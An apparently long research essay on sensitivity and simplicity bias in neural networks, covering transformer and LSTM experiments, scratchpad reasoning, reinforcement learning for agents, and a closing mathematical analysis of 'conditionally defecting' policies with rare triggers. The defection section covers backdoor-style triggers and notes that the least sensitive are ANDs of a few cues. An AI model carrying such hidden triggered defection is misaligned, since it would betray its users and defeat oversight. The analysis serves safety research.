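Estimating a task's sensitivity also requires the right answer for every altered sentence. Hahn and colleagues took these answers from RoBERTa for most of their 15 tasks. RoBERTa is a pretrained transformer, which they trained further on each task. Judging the sentiment of a review had low sensitivity, with most inputs below three. Recognising duplicate questions on Quora (the QQP dataset) also had low sensitivity.

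The highest values came from three tasks meant to require reasoning: deciding whether one text follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC), and what a pronoun refers to (WSC). In one RTE example, the first text describes how Steve Jobs resigned from Apple, and the second states that he worked for Apple. The researchers found five places where a change could break the inference, such as replacing the second "Apple" with "Google".

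RoBERTa's erratic answers to odd sentences could also produce high sensitivity values. To check this, Hahn and colleagues asked people to label altered sentences from RTE and from a sentiment task. Sensitivities based on the human labels correlated strongly with the original ones (0.91 and 0.85). The human labels gave somewhat lower values on RTE, but the gap between the two tasks remained. In a second test, people looked for separate ways to reverse the answer by rewriting parts of a text, and they found more on RTE.

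More sensitive tasks tended to be harder for simple models. Across tasks, sensitivity correlated at −0.71 with how much a model that averages word vectors improved on always guessing the most common answer. For an LSTM without pretraining, the correlation was −0.82. A mathematical bound explains the first correlation. If a model averages features of at most *k* neighbouring words and then applies a smooth function, its block sensitivity is at most a constant times *k*², however long the text is.

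For the pretrained RoBERTa the correlation was close to zero, at −0.05, although within the sentiment task the model made more mistakes on the more sensitive reviews. Hahn and colleagues suggest that pretraining produces internal representations from which a low-sensitivity final step can extract the answer. The whole network could then compute a sensitive function of the words even if that step were biased toward low sensitivity. But these tasks are far less sensitive than parity, where changing any symbol changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin note that a low-sensitivity bias need not help in practice, and that their theory predicts good generalisation only to the extent that real data has bounded sensitivity.

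How hard a function is to learn also depends on its structure, not just its sensitivity. When Hahn and colleagues trained LSTMs on random functions of 7 to 15 bits, they learned the low-sensitivity functions quickly but did little better than chance on the high-sensitivity ones, even after 100,000 steps. Yet LSTMs learn 40-bit parity, which has a regular structure that a random function of similar sensitivity lacks.

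The LSTM performed at chance on RTE, and its sensitivity was about 0.5 on every input. So on real tasks too, a failure to learn can be mistaken for a preference for simple functions.

### Noise in images and word vectors

Vasudeva and colleagues add Gaussian noise to one token's vector at a time, so they don't have to choose replacement words. In an image, a token is a small square patch of pixels. They define sensitivity as the probability that adding noise to one randomly chosen token changes the prediction. They measure it on the training examples because they want to know which function training selected rather than how well it generalises.

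| Data | Transformer | Other architectures |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ViT-simple 0.0014, ViT-small 0.0050 | ResNet-18 0.0827, ConvMixer 0.0829, DenseNet-121 0.3673 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ViT-small 0.0147 | ResNet-18 0.0516 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ViT-small 0.0098 | Convolutional network 0.0453, fully connected networks 0.0505 and 0.0559 |
| ImageNet, pretrained models | ViT-L/16 0.0191 | ConvNext 0.0342 |
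| MRPC, trained from scratch | RoBERTa architecture 0.002 | LSTM 0.15 |
| QQP, trained from scratch | RoBERTa architecture 0.03 | LSTM 0.09 |

Noise strength varies between datasets, so only values in the same row are comparable. ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and ConvNext are convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels. On CIFAR-10, all the networks reached similar training accuracy, but ResNet-18 was about 17 times as sensitive as ViT-small.

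Vision transformers' low sensitivity doesn't come from patches alone, though receiving images as patches might help them tolerate noise confined to one patch. Vasudeva and colleagues tested this by including ConvMixer, which also takes in patches but uses convolutions instead of attention. It was as sensitive as ResNet-18. Changing the number of layers or attention heads made little difference, and training with Adam instead of plain gradient descent raised sensitivity only slightly.

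The size of the gap depends on the kind of noise. When Vasudeva and colleagues spread weaker noise over the whole image, ResNet-18 had a sensitivity of 0.0172 and ViT-small 0.0082, so the ratio fell from 17 to about two. They prefer noise on single patches because it separates the architectures more clearly, but that is no reason to think the larger ratio measures their bias more accurately.

The ImageNet comparison is the only one in the table between large pretrained models, and its gap is less than twofold. It supports the claim that the difference persists at a larger scale, but it involves only one model of each kind, and the two differ in more than their use of attention.

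### Penalising sensitivity

Vasudeva and colleagues also deliberately lowered a transformer's sensitivity. During training on CIFAR-10, they added noise to a random image patch and penalised the network for any change in its output. They then measured sharpness by perturbing the trained network's weights.

With the penalty, the average change in output fell from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of predictions that changed fell from 53% to 40%. The share of changed predictions is the more reliable measure, because a network can reduce both the penalty and the average change just by making all its outputs smaller. The penalised network also performed better on corrupted images, especially noisy and blurred ones.

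A linear model shows why the two properties might go together. Its output is the product $\theta^\top x$ of its weights and its input, so a change in the input has the same effect on the output as a suitable change in the weights:

$$\theta^\top(x+\Delta x)=(\theta+\Delta\theta)^\top x,\qquad \Delta\theta=\frac{\theta^\top\Delta x}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\,x .$$

A transformer isn't linear, so this is only an analogy, but the experiment suggests something similar holds. Hahn and Rofin's theorem shows that highly sensitive functions have sharp solutions on long inputs. In the experiment, lowering sensitivity made the solution flatter on ordinary images, where nobody knows the true function. The result comes from one small network and one dataset.

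### Conflicting results on language

For the language results in the table, Vasudeva and colleagues trained RoBERTa's architecture from scratch on MRPC or QQP alone, instead of using pretrained weights, so that the comparison with LSTMs would be fair. Both datasets are far smaller than the text used to pretrain a language model.

The noise was also large. The researchers rescaled each token's vector so that its entries had a variance of 1, then added noise with a variance of 15. This made the noise almost four times as large as the vector, which is closer to deleting a word than to altering it slightly. They report similar results with a variance of 4, which still makes the noise twice as large as the vector.

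The MRPC result is also suspicious because Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell estimate that MRPC is one of the most sensitive tasks and QQP one of the least, while the transformers trained from scratch had a sensitivity of only 0.002 on MRPC and 0.03 on QQP. The two measures differ, so the reversed order isn't a contradiction. But 0.002 is so low that the network may have memorised its training pairs in a way that hardly depends on any single word, or may have learned little of the task. In either case, the 75-fold gap would be poor evidence that transformers prefer simple solutions to the task itself.

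Bhattamishra and colleagues looked for the same gap on film reviews, but their transformers did not end up less sensitive than their LSTMs. They trained both architectures on two sentiment datasets, SST (67,349 training examples) and IMDB (22,156), and measured sensitivity in three ways. Two replaced one word at a time with a random word from the vocabulary. One of these recorded how often the predicted label changed, and the other recorded how far the predicted probabilities moved. The third added noise with a variance of 15 to one word's vector. Both architectures became more sensitive as they learned.

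The third measure is close to the one Vasudeva and colleagues used, so the choice of measure probably doesn't explain the whole disagreement. The tasks may explain more of it. Sentiment has low sensitivity, and many words in a review indicate the same label, so both architectures can fit the data with an insensitive function. Real labels also constrain the learned function more than the 1,000 random labels on which transformers and LSTMs did differ, because similar reviews usually have the same label. Nobody has tested these explanations, so the evidence that transformers learn less sensitive functions of text than LSTMs do remains mixed.

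In a separate comparison on SST, Bhattamishra and colleagues found that a pretrained RoBERTa was less sensitive and more accurate than transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch. Across all the models, higher sensitivity to word replacement correlated with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. RoBERTa has the same basic design as the transformers trained from scratch, so the difference must come from pretraining, size or other details of training. Low sensitivity in a large language model is therefore not, on its own, evidence of an architectural bias.

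### Disturbing every token at once

A model may tolerate any single disturbance and still fail when many occur together. This is one reason to measure noise stability, which Haris and colleagues propose in place of average sensitivity. They object that average sensitivity is difficult to apply to real-valued inputs and doesn't explain why pretrained models rely on so few tokens.

Haris and colleagues fed sequences of 256 tokens to GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, and measured roughly how fast each model's output changes as the vector at a given position changes. Between five and ten positions each accounted for at least a tenth of the total. The researchers derive an upper limit of 1,024 such positions from Friedgut's theorem, which links low average sensitivity to dependence on few inputs, and conclude that average sensitivity does not capture this concentration on a few positions.

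The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the influences of all positions add up to the total, so in any function at most ten positions can each account for a tenth of it. The figure of 1,024 only shows how loose the bound in Friedgut's theorem is. The measurements do show strong concentration, since five of the 256 positions had at least half of the influence. But the first and last positions were consistently the most influential, so some of the concentration depends on a token's position rather than on whether it is informative. Every token also had some influence, so none of the models was strictly sparse.

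Noise stability has a clearer advantage as a limit on Fourier weight. Suppose that noise leaves at least a share 1 − δ of a function's total squared weight, so that $\mathrm{Stab}_\rho(f)\ge(1-\delta)\lVert f\rVert^2$. Terms of degree *T* or more lose at least a share $1-\rho^T$ of their weight, and all the losses together come to at most δ. The share of weight at degree *T* or above is therefore at most

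$$\frac{\delta}{1-\rho^{T}} .$$

Average sensitivity gives the limit $s(f)/T$ instead. For degrees of 15 and above on 256 tokens, Haris and colleagues report these limits:

| Model | From noise stability | From average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.0157 | 0.043 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

These are the most direct signs that pretrained language models compute functions with little weight on large groups of tokens. But the stability limit assumes Gaussian inputs, and the vectors of real text are not Gaussian. The total weight also includes the constant term, so a model whose output hardly varies would get a low value regardless of the rest of its function. Finally, the comparison includes only transformers, so it can't show that other architectures would score differently.

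The theory in the same paper describes how noise passes through a network. If each position in an attention layer attends almost entirely to itself, the correlation between the clean and noisy outputs is proportional to ρ, the correlation between the clean and noisy inputs. With random attention weights, each position attends to a single other position, and noise can also lower the output correlation by changing which one. The output correlation is then proportional to $\rho\,s(\rho)$, where $s(\rho)$ is the probability that the attended position stays the same.

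Extending this to many layers worked less well. A simplified calculation predicted that stability in a deep transformer would level off above zero, but in tests it fell to zero whenever the layers shrank their inputs. Haris and colleagues suspect that attention changes the distribution of the vectors in a way their calculation ignores. The theory also leaves out layer normalisation, so it doesn't address the amplification that, in Hahn and Rofin's account, makes parity brittle.

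Haris and colleagues trained small transformers with a reward for giving similar outputs on clean and disturbed inputs. On modular addition, the reward cut the time to generalise from about 4,500 steps to 3,300, and the gain on sparse parity was similar. On next-word prediction, a transformer trained with the reward reached 70% accuracy in 1,000 steps instead of 4,000. That transformer had vectors of only 30 entries, a vocabulary of 500 words and 1,000 training examples, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

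Without the reward, stability started high and fell during training. On sparse parity, it began to fall well before performance on new examples improved, and it approached the true function's stability.

### Rewording a prompt

Researchers mostly measure the sensitivity of today's large language models by rewording or reformatting a question without changing its meaning, then checking whether the model still gives the right answer. If a strong bias toward low sensitivity held in models this large, these changes should have little effect.

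Many evaluations have found that a prompt's wording matters a lot. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test instances, in which rewording prompts changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In another evaluation, the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, gave results 45 percentage points apart. Even the order of the worked examples in a prompt can cause large swings in accuracy, according to *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025).

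Reports differ on whether larger models are more robust to changes in the prompt. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) cites research in which changing the prompt's format moved accuracy by up to 76 points, and larger models were no more robust. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites one comparison in which larger models were more robust, and another in which even strong models did much worse on their least favourable prompts.

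*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. It traced much of this apparent sensitivity to rigid scoring methods, which often mark a correct answer as wrong because it uses different words. This weakens the older results considerably, since changing a prompt's format can change only the wording of a model's answer.

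*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also found stable behaviour when models faced choices such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Across 262 pairs of original and reworded questions, four models showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living being first. But the study compared overall rates, so opposite changes on different questions could have cancelled out.

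None of these results translates directly into average sensitivity. A reworded prompt changes many tokens at once, and small effects can add up. If each of 50 changed tokens had an independent 1% chance of altering the answer, the answer would change about 40% of the time. The gap between the best and worst prompts is also closer to maximum sensitivity than to the average, because a model can be steady under nearly all wordings and still fail badly under one.

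The prompt results are therefore evidence against the idea that pretrained transformers are insensitive to every harmless change, but they don't refute a bias toward low average sensitivity. They don't support one either, because they vary the prompt and not the architecture. A direct test would train a transformer and a different kind of network on the same large text corpus until they performed equally well, then compare how often plausible small edits to the input change their answers.

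## What carries over to agents that act in many steps

Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it act repeatedly. The model reads a task, writes some reasoning, calls a tool such as a code interpreter, reads the result, and continues until it ends the run. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, which makes the actions in rewarded runs more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps everything the agent has seen so far to its next action. The theorems about sensitivity cover a much simpler case, an encoder that reads one random string of bits and gives one yes-or-no answer.

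### One pass through the network

An agent's model makes one pass through its layers for every token it writes, and this is where the theorems come closest to applying.

Average sensitivity counts all strings equally, but an agent reads only code, web pages, error messages and the like. Suppose every 40-bit string that occurs ends in a check bit that makes the number of ones even. Parity then has the same answer on every string the network will see, though it has the highest possible sensitivity over all strings. Conversely, a function that answers "no" to anything except grammatical English is almost constant on random strings but may vary a great deal on real ones. The strength of the bias on the inputs an agent reads is therefore unknown. An agent's actions also partly determine what it reads next, so two policies may face quite different inputs.

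Input length is the one respect in which agents are closer to the theorems than the small experiments were. The theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, and an agent's history can get very long. Hahn and Rofin's bound on amplification for parity keeps rising with length, so long histories should, if anything, strengthen the bias against computing functions in a single pass when they depend on most of the input. But few decisions require an agent to take account of every token it has read.

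Most language models are decoders, which cannot attend to later positions, and the evidence on how this restriction affects learning is mixed. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small decoders on a minimal planning task that uses a star-shaped graph, whose arms all start at one node. The model reads a shuffled list of the graph's edges, the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm from the start. Choosing the first node after the start requires tracing the arm back from its end. With ordinary training, the decoders did no better than picking an arm at random, even on a graph of nine nodes. They could learn the task when the edges of each arm appeared in order, so the restriction on attention accounts for some of the difficulty. But it seemed to help in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments with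 meaningless symbols. It is unknown whether the restriction strengthens or weakens the bias toward low sensitivity.

Frydenlund's results also suggest that sensitivity doesn't explain every failure. Frydenlund found little empirical support for an earlier conjecture that the planning task is hard because the answer depends on one token, the name of the target node. Masking some of the tokens the model could read during training made the task learnable, apparently because the model then had to learn parts of the search separately.

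The assumption of a single output bit matters little for one token, because any yes-or-no question about that token, such as whether it begins a command to delete a file, defines a Boolean function. The assumption matters far more once the agent writes many tokens and reads them back.

### Writing out the steps

Hahn and Rofin cover this case in Theorem 7. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads one symbol at a time. Its next state depends only on its current state and that symbol. If a transformer has to name the final state in one pass, the answer may depend on every symbol. If it instead writes each state on a scratchpad before working out the next, the theorem shows that the sensitivity of each step stays constant however long the input is.

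The proof takes a few lines. Let *X* be the set of states and Σ the set of symbols. Encoding one state and one symbol takes about $\log_2|X|+\log_2|\Sigma|$ bits, and the next state depends on nothing else. Flipping any other bit of the input or the scratchpad leaves the step unchanged, so

$$s(\text{one step})\ \le\ \log_2|X|+\log_2|\Sigma| .$$

The automaton for parity has two states and two symbols, so the limit is 2. If $x_i$ is the *i*-th bit and $t_i$ is the parity of the first *i* bits (1 for odd), then

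$$t_i = x_i\oplus t_{i-1},\qquad t_0=0,$$

where ⊕ gives 1 when its two bits differ and 0 otherwise. Flipping either bit always changes the result, so every step after the first has a sensitivity of exactly 2. For two strings that differ only in their first bit, the scratchpads look like this:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of 1011 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
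| Bits of 0011 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Running parity | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Changing the first bit before the calculation starts flips every entry, including the answer. Changing it just before step 4 has no effect, because the first three entries are already written and that step uses only the third entry and the fourth bit. The whole calculation has maximum sensitivity, since changing any one input bit at the start changes the answer, although no step depends on more than two bits.

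A network trained on such scratchpads can fit the data equally well in two ways, because in correct examples the *i*-th entry is both the previous entry combined with one new bit and the parity of all *i* bits so far. Using the previous entry gives a sensitivity of 2, while ignoring the scratchpad and recomputing the parity gives a sensitivity of *i* at step *i*. A bias toward low sensitivity should therefore favour using the scratchpad, but then a mistake in one entry carries into later ones. If each step goes wrong independently 0.1% of the time, the final answer for 300 bits is right only about 77% of the time.

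Hahn and Rofin trained a small transformer whose encoder reads the string and whose decoder writes the running parities as a scratchpad. Its sharpness rose little with length and was still low at about 300 bits, while sharpness in their single-pass networks was already near 1 at 30 bits. The levels aren't strictly comparable, because the single-pass networks used vectors of 128 entries and the scratchpad network used vectors of only 32. But the small rise with length doesn't depend on that comparison, and it fits the theory, which requires brittleness only when sensitivity grows in proportion to length.

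### Learning to compute in steps

Theorem 7 shows that one obstacle disappears, but leaves open how fast training then finds the solution. Kim and Suzuki (2024) study this question in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, for a one-layer transformer learning the parity of *k* unknown bits among *d*. They prove that when the model is trained only on final answers and *k* is a fixed share of *d*, any method that uses slightly inaccurate gradients can need a prohibitive number of steps if an adversary chooses the inaccuracies.

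They then split the calculation into a tree of pairs. For eight relevant bits, the network computes the parity of four pairs, combines those results into two, and combines the two into the answer. During training, it receives the correct earlier results at each stage (teacher forcing) and a penalty for every wrong intermediate result. A single gradient update is then enough to learn the task, with a number of examples that grows slightly faster than $d^2$.

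One update is enough because the right inputs can be identified from the start of training. If the bits are coded as −1 and +1, and $x_m=x_a x_b$ is one of the intermediate parities, then the product $x_m x_a x_b$ equals 1 in every example, while the product with any wrong pair averages close to zero. These averages appear in the gradient, so the first update raises the attention on positions *a* and *b* and almost no others. A label that depends on 32 bits has no such relationship with any pair of inputs.

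Kim and Suzuki also trained the model on 100,000 strings of 64 bits, 32 of them relevant. Without intermediate results, it never did better than guessing. With teacher forcing, it learned the task. When it had to build on its own intermediate results, early errors spoiled the later stages and it failed. It succeeded when a filter held back each stage until the previous one had become informative. In theory, training with the filter takes only $\log_2 k$ updates for $k$ relevant bits, or five for 32 bits.

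Running results also reduce the amount of data needed. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, prove that a one-layer transformer can learn such a parity from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the string if the examples include running results. Without them, the number grows exponentially with *k*, given a limit on the memory available during training. The same network can represent the function either way, so the difference is in learning it. After training with running results, the attention at each step falls almost entirely on the one new bit that the step needs. The running results turn a function of many inputs into a chain of two-input functions, which attention handles well.

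These proofs don't quite explain the trouble with full parity. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that the difficulty in such proofs comes from having to find an unknown set of bits among a vast number of candidates. Full parity requires no such search, because every bit counts. Written steps help with full parity by lowering sensitivity and with partial parity by shortening the search.

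### How much an agent has to write

Amiri and colleagues prove that a scratchpad for full parity must grow at least in proportion to the input. They extend Hahn's early proof for hard attention to decoders that write before answering. As in Hahn's proof, fixing some of the input bits makes everything the network computes at any position depend on only a few of the remaining free bits. Fixing a few more bits for each written token then determines the whole scratchpad and the answer. If the scratchpad grew more slowly than the input, many bits would still be free. Flipping any one of them would change the parity but not the answer, so the network would be wrong on some inputs.

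The same argument applies to computing the middle digits of a product, finding the median of a list of numbers, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. In Amiri and colleagues' experiments on multiplication without a scratchpad, transformers made most of their errors on the middle digits, which are the most sensitive. On parity, with strings of up to 500 bits, transformers succeeded when they wrote only about every third running result, which raises the sensitivity of a step from 2 to 4, but not when the gaps were much longer. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote reasoning whose length grew at least in proportion to the input. The theorem is about the worst case and assumes an idealised form of attention. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention could learn a much shorter scratchpad.

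Extra computing time alone is not enough. Under the theorem, a model that can write only meaningless filler, such as dots, needs a number of dots that grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. In the experiments, dots helped much less than real steps. In this setting, a highly sensitive calculation has to leave information in the text. That may be somewhat useful to people who monitor an agent's reasoning, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the information will be in a form they would recognise.

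A bound on one forward pass therefore does not bound what a reasoning agent can compute over a whole trajectory. In the same idealised model, a transformer with a scratchpad can simulate any ordinary computer program, using a number of tokens proportional to the program's running time. Such a transformer can compute high-sensitivity functions if it generates enough tokens.

Tools can reduce that work further, and Amiri and colleagues mention them as one way around the limit. An agent with a code interpreter can write the one-line program for parity and run it on a file without reading the file. The agent's output is then about as long as the program, so a function's description length is again a reasonable guide to how hard it is to carry out. This weakens parity as a counterexample to Hubinger's measure of simplicity, but it doesn't restore his argument, because an agent's ability to carry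 out a calculation doesn't show that training would lead it to do so. The decision to begin the calculation is still the output of a single pass, so whatever bias applies to single passes applies to that decision.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Reinforcement learning for agents starts from pretrained weights. Kövér and colleagues' result is about weights drawn at random, so we can conclude little from it about a pretrained model, whose weights may lie in the regions that a random draw would miss. This weakens the case for a bias. Hahn and Rofin's result on sharpness still applies, because it holds for any weights that compute a sensitive function, however training arrived at them.

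Pretraining also raises the question of whether to measure a policy's sensitivity to tokens or to features. A pretrained network represents many features of a text, such as its language, its topic, or whether its author is annoyed. If *h*(*x*) denotes the features of an input *x*, and further training only has to learn a function *g* of those features, then the policy is *g*(*h*(*x*)). Its sensitivity to tokens can differ greatly from *g*'s sensitivity to features.

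In an extreme case, a network might already have the parity of a 40-bit string as one of its features. It could then learn to report the parity by copying that feature. The function has a sensitivity of 1 when counted over features and 40 when counted over bits. A more ordinary example is the rule "apologise if the customer is annoyed". Annoyance may depend on any of a hundred words in a message, but the rule needs only one feature, which the network probably has.

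Conversely, a function that looks simple in terms of letters can be complicated in terms of the features the network represents. Wen and colleagues mention that large language models have trouble counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" unless they reason in steps. The count depends on ten letters, but the model receives tokens that each cover several letters, and it may have no feature for the spelling.

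So starting from a pretrained network probably weakens the bias against some token-sensitive functions, namely those that the network's existing features make easy. This fits the earlier finding by Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell that a task's sensitivity did not predict how well a pretrained RoBERTa would do on it. Whether further training favors functions with low sensitivity to changes in features is a separate question. It is hard to test because it requires a list of the features a network uses, and changing one feature while holding the others fixed may put the network in a state that no real input would produce.

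### Training on rewards instead of labels

The theorems and most of the experiments compare functions that fit a fixed set of labelled examples. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples, and their distribution shifts as the model changes. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can affect learning a maximally sensitive function.

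In one study, researchers trained decoders from scratch to compute the parity of 50 bits. A quarter of the training examples gave the running parities before the answer, and the rest gave only the answer. After millions of examples, the models still did no better than chance when they always chose the likeliest token, and their answers were one bit long. The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning, which in the main runs rewarded a correct final bit. Accuracy rose to 100% almost at once, and answers grew from one bit to 50.

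The models had learned the long answers during the first stage but seldom gave them. Let *p* be the share of long answers among a model's responses. Long answers are right and short ones are guesses, which are right half the time. In the simplest form of the method, the model trains only on its own correct responses, and among those the share of long answers is

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+\frac12(1-p)}=\frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

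This takes *p* from 25% to 40%, then to 57% and 73%. The same formula explains a threshold that Tsilivis and colleagues found in the first stage. A long answer begins with the first running parity, which is the first bit of the string. After writing a token that matches that bit, the model either stops, if the token was a guess at the final answer, or continues. It continues with probability 2*p*/(1 + *p*), which is more than one half when *p* is more than one third. When *p* is below one third, a model that always picks the more likely option gives short answers and performs at chance. One round of reinforcement learning raises *p* from 25% to above this threshold.

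Reinforcement learning led these models to produce the responses in which every step has low sensitivity, rather than teaching them to compute parity in one pass. The policy as a whole then computed parity, which has the highest possible sensitivity. Low sensitivity per step probably determined which kind of response the models could learn in the first stage. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched from that stage to reinforcement learning too early, the answers sometimes grew longer without becoming correct.

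Rewards also leave more room for inductive bias than labels do, because many ways of behaving can earn the same reward. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) analyse a task on a graph made of two separate chains. The model is given a starting node and must name the last node in the same chain. A one-layer transformer can follow the chain link by link. It can also wander, stepping mostly backward, and still reach the right end nearly every time. Both behaviours earn nearly the same reward, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

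For a simplified transformer with linear attention, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning leads the model to take the direct route if enough training examples start near the end of a chain. The model then also succeeds from starting points farther from the end than any it trained on. If these easy examples are too rare, the model learns essentially nothing, even after exponentially many training steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues also report supporting experiments with language models on mathematical problems.

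Sensitivity does not explain whether the model goes directly or wanders. In both cases, its next step depends only on the current node and the edges that touch it, so the two policies are about equally sparse at each step. The difference comes from how training rewards progress and from the mix of easy and hard examples. Replacing a fixed dataset with rewards therefore weakens the limits that low sensitivity places on the whole policy and gives more weight to factors that the sensitivity theorems leave out.

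### Measuring the simplicity of a policy

Some research on reinforcement learning does measure a form of simplicity. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *SimBa*, designed a network for controlling simulated bodies and scored its simplicity with a Fourier transform. If $\tilde f(k)$ is the strength of the frequency *k* in the network's output, their measure of complexity is

$$c(f)=\frac{\sum_k k\,\tilde f(k)}{\sum_k \tilde f(k)} .$$

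This score is the average frequency in a network's function, much as average sensitivity is the average size of the groups of inputs in a Boolean function's expansion. A network with a low score changes its output gradually as its input changes. On a set of difficult movement tasks, adding connections that carry the input past each layer raised the average return (the total reward in an episode) by 50 points over a standard network. Adding layer normalisation instead raised it by 150 points, and the full design raised it by 550. Designs with a stronger bias toward simple functions also gained more from extra parameters.

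Lee and colleagues scored networks with random weights on a grid of two-dimensional inputs, not the policies that training produced. They explain that the data keep changing during reinforcement learning, which makes trained networks hard to compare. Their networks were also not transformers. When they compared designs at larger sizes, they enlarged the critic, which estimates future reward, because enlarging the network that chooses actions had brought little benefit. The results suggest that a bias toward smooth functions helps reinforcement learning, but they provide little evidence about which policy the bias selects.

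A more direct approach would be to treat goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, as a choice between functions. Suppose an agent trains on game levels in which a coin always lies at the far right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward in every level. Moving the coin changes only what the first policy does, so "go right" is less sensitive to the coin's position. If agents trained this way go right when the coin is elsewhere, the cause could be a bias toward low sensitivity. It could also be that walls and floors are easier to learn from than coins, so a useful test would have to vary the sensitivity of the two policies while keeping them equally easy to learn.

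None of these experiments measures the average sensitivity of a language-model agent's policy. Such a measurement would first need a unit of change, for instance one field in the output of a tool or one fact in the task, together with plausible replacements for it. It would also need to sample histories from the agent's own runs, since those are the inputs it meets. Agents choose actions at random to some degree, so the natural comparison is between probabilities. If π(· | *h*) gives the probability of each next action after the history *h*, and $h^{(i)}$ is the same history with its *i*-th part replaced, one could define the sensitivity of a single step as

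$$S_{\text{step}}=\mathbb E_h\sum_i \tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid h)-\pi(a\mid h^{(i)})\big| .$$

For a deterministic policy, each term is 0 or 1, so the sum is the number of replacements that change the action, just as sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change a function's output.

Measuring the sensitivity of a whole trajectory means letting the agent continue from each altered history and comparing how the runs end. With 200 histories of 50 parts each, and 20 runs from every original and altered version to average out chance, that comes to 204,000 runs. Measuring the sensitivity of single steps takes less computation but can't replace this. For example, a policy that computes parity on a scratchpad has a step sensitivity of 2 on strings of any length, while the sensitivity of its final answer equals the length of the string.

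## The sensitivity of a policy that defects under a condition

A conditionally defecting policy is the intended policy with its answers changed on some inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the intended policy's answer to a yes-or-no question about its next action, such as whether to delete a file, after reading a string $x$ of $n$ bits. Let the trigger function $t(x)$ be 1 where the policy defects and 0 elsewhere. The defecting policy is then

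$$g(x)=f(x)\oplus t(x),$$

and the defection rate $p$ is the share of the $2^n$ strings at which $t$ is 1. If an agent deletes the file whenever it reads a certain word, only the inputs where it should have kept the file count as defections.

O'Donnell (2021) gives the main inequalities for such functions in a textbook on Boolean functions. The calculation below, which applies them to defection, is original and not a published result.

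### The effect of a rare exception

Call two strings neighbours if they differ in exactly one bit. A policy's average sensitivity is twice the number of neighbouring pairs on which it gives different answers, divided by $2^n$, because each such pair adds 1 to the sensitivity of both its members. Replacing *f* by *g* can affect a pair only if at least one of its members is a trigger input. There are $p2^n$ trigger inputs and each belongs to *n* pairs, so the replacement affects at most $pn2^n$ pairs. Therefore

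$$|s(g)-s(f)|\ \le\ \frac{2\,pn2^n}{2^n}=2pn .$$

With 1,000 bits and a defection rate of one in a million, the two policies' sensitivities differ by at most 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The argument doesn't depend on what the trigger is or how the policy recognises it, and it also works for more than two actions.

Noise stability differs even less between the two policies. A uniformly random string is still uniformly random after noise is applied to all its bits, so the chance that the original or the noisy string is a trigger input is at most 2*p*. The probability that the noise changes the policy's answer therefore differs between *f* and *g* by at most 2*p*, or 0.000002 in the example, for inputs of any length.

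For two actions there is also an exact formula. If a flip changes both *f* and *t*, the two changes cancel and *g* stays the same, so

$$s(g)=s(f)+s(t)-2c,$$

where *c* is the average number of single-bit flips that change both. If the intended policy gives the same answer everywhere ("never delete"), *c* is zero and the defecting policy is exactly as sensitive as its trigger. Otherwise defection can also lower a policy's average sensitivity.

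### The least sensitive triggers

A trigger cannot be arbitrarily insensitive for its size. O'Donnell states that for any *p* up to one half,

$$s(t)\ \ge\ 2p\log_2\frac1p .$$

In other words, at least $\log_2(1/p)$ of the single-bit flips switch the trigger off, on average over trigger inputs. This follows from counting information. A string drawn at random from the $p2^n$ trigger inputs carries $n-\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information. If flipping bit *i* would leave the trigger on, both values of bit *i* are equally likely given the rest of the string, so that bit carries one bit of information that the others lack. These contributions cannot add up to more than the total, so on average at most $n-\log_2(1/p)$ flips leave the trigger on, and the rest switch it off.

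An AND of *k* one-bit cues attains the bound. Its defection rate is $2^{-k}$, any one of exactly *k* single-bit flips switches it off, and its average sensitivity is $2k/2^k$. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2017) recount in *On a biased edge isoperimetric inequality for the discrete cube* that only ANDs attain the bound, including ANDs that require some cues to be absent. Ellis had shown earlier that any trigger close to the minimum is close to an AND. If a trigger has defection rate $p$ and the average number of flips that switch it off exceeds $\log_2(1/p)$ by a small ε, then it differs from some AND on a set of inputs whose size is at most of order $\varepsilon/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ times the number of inputs that set off the trigger.

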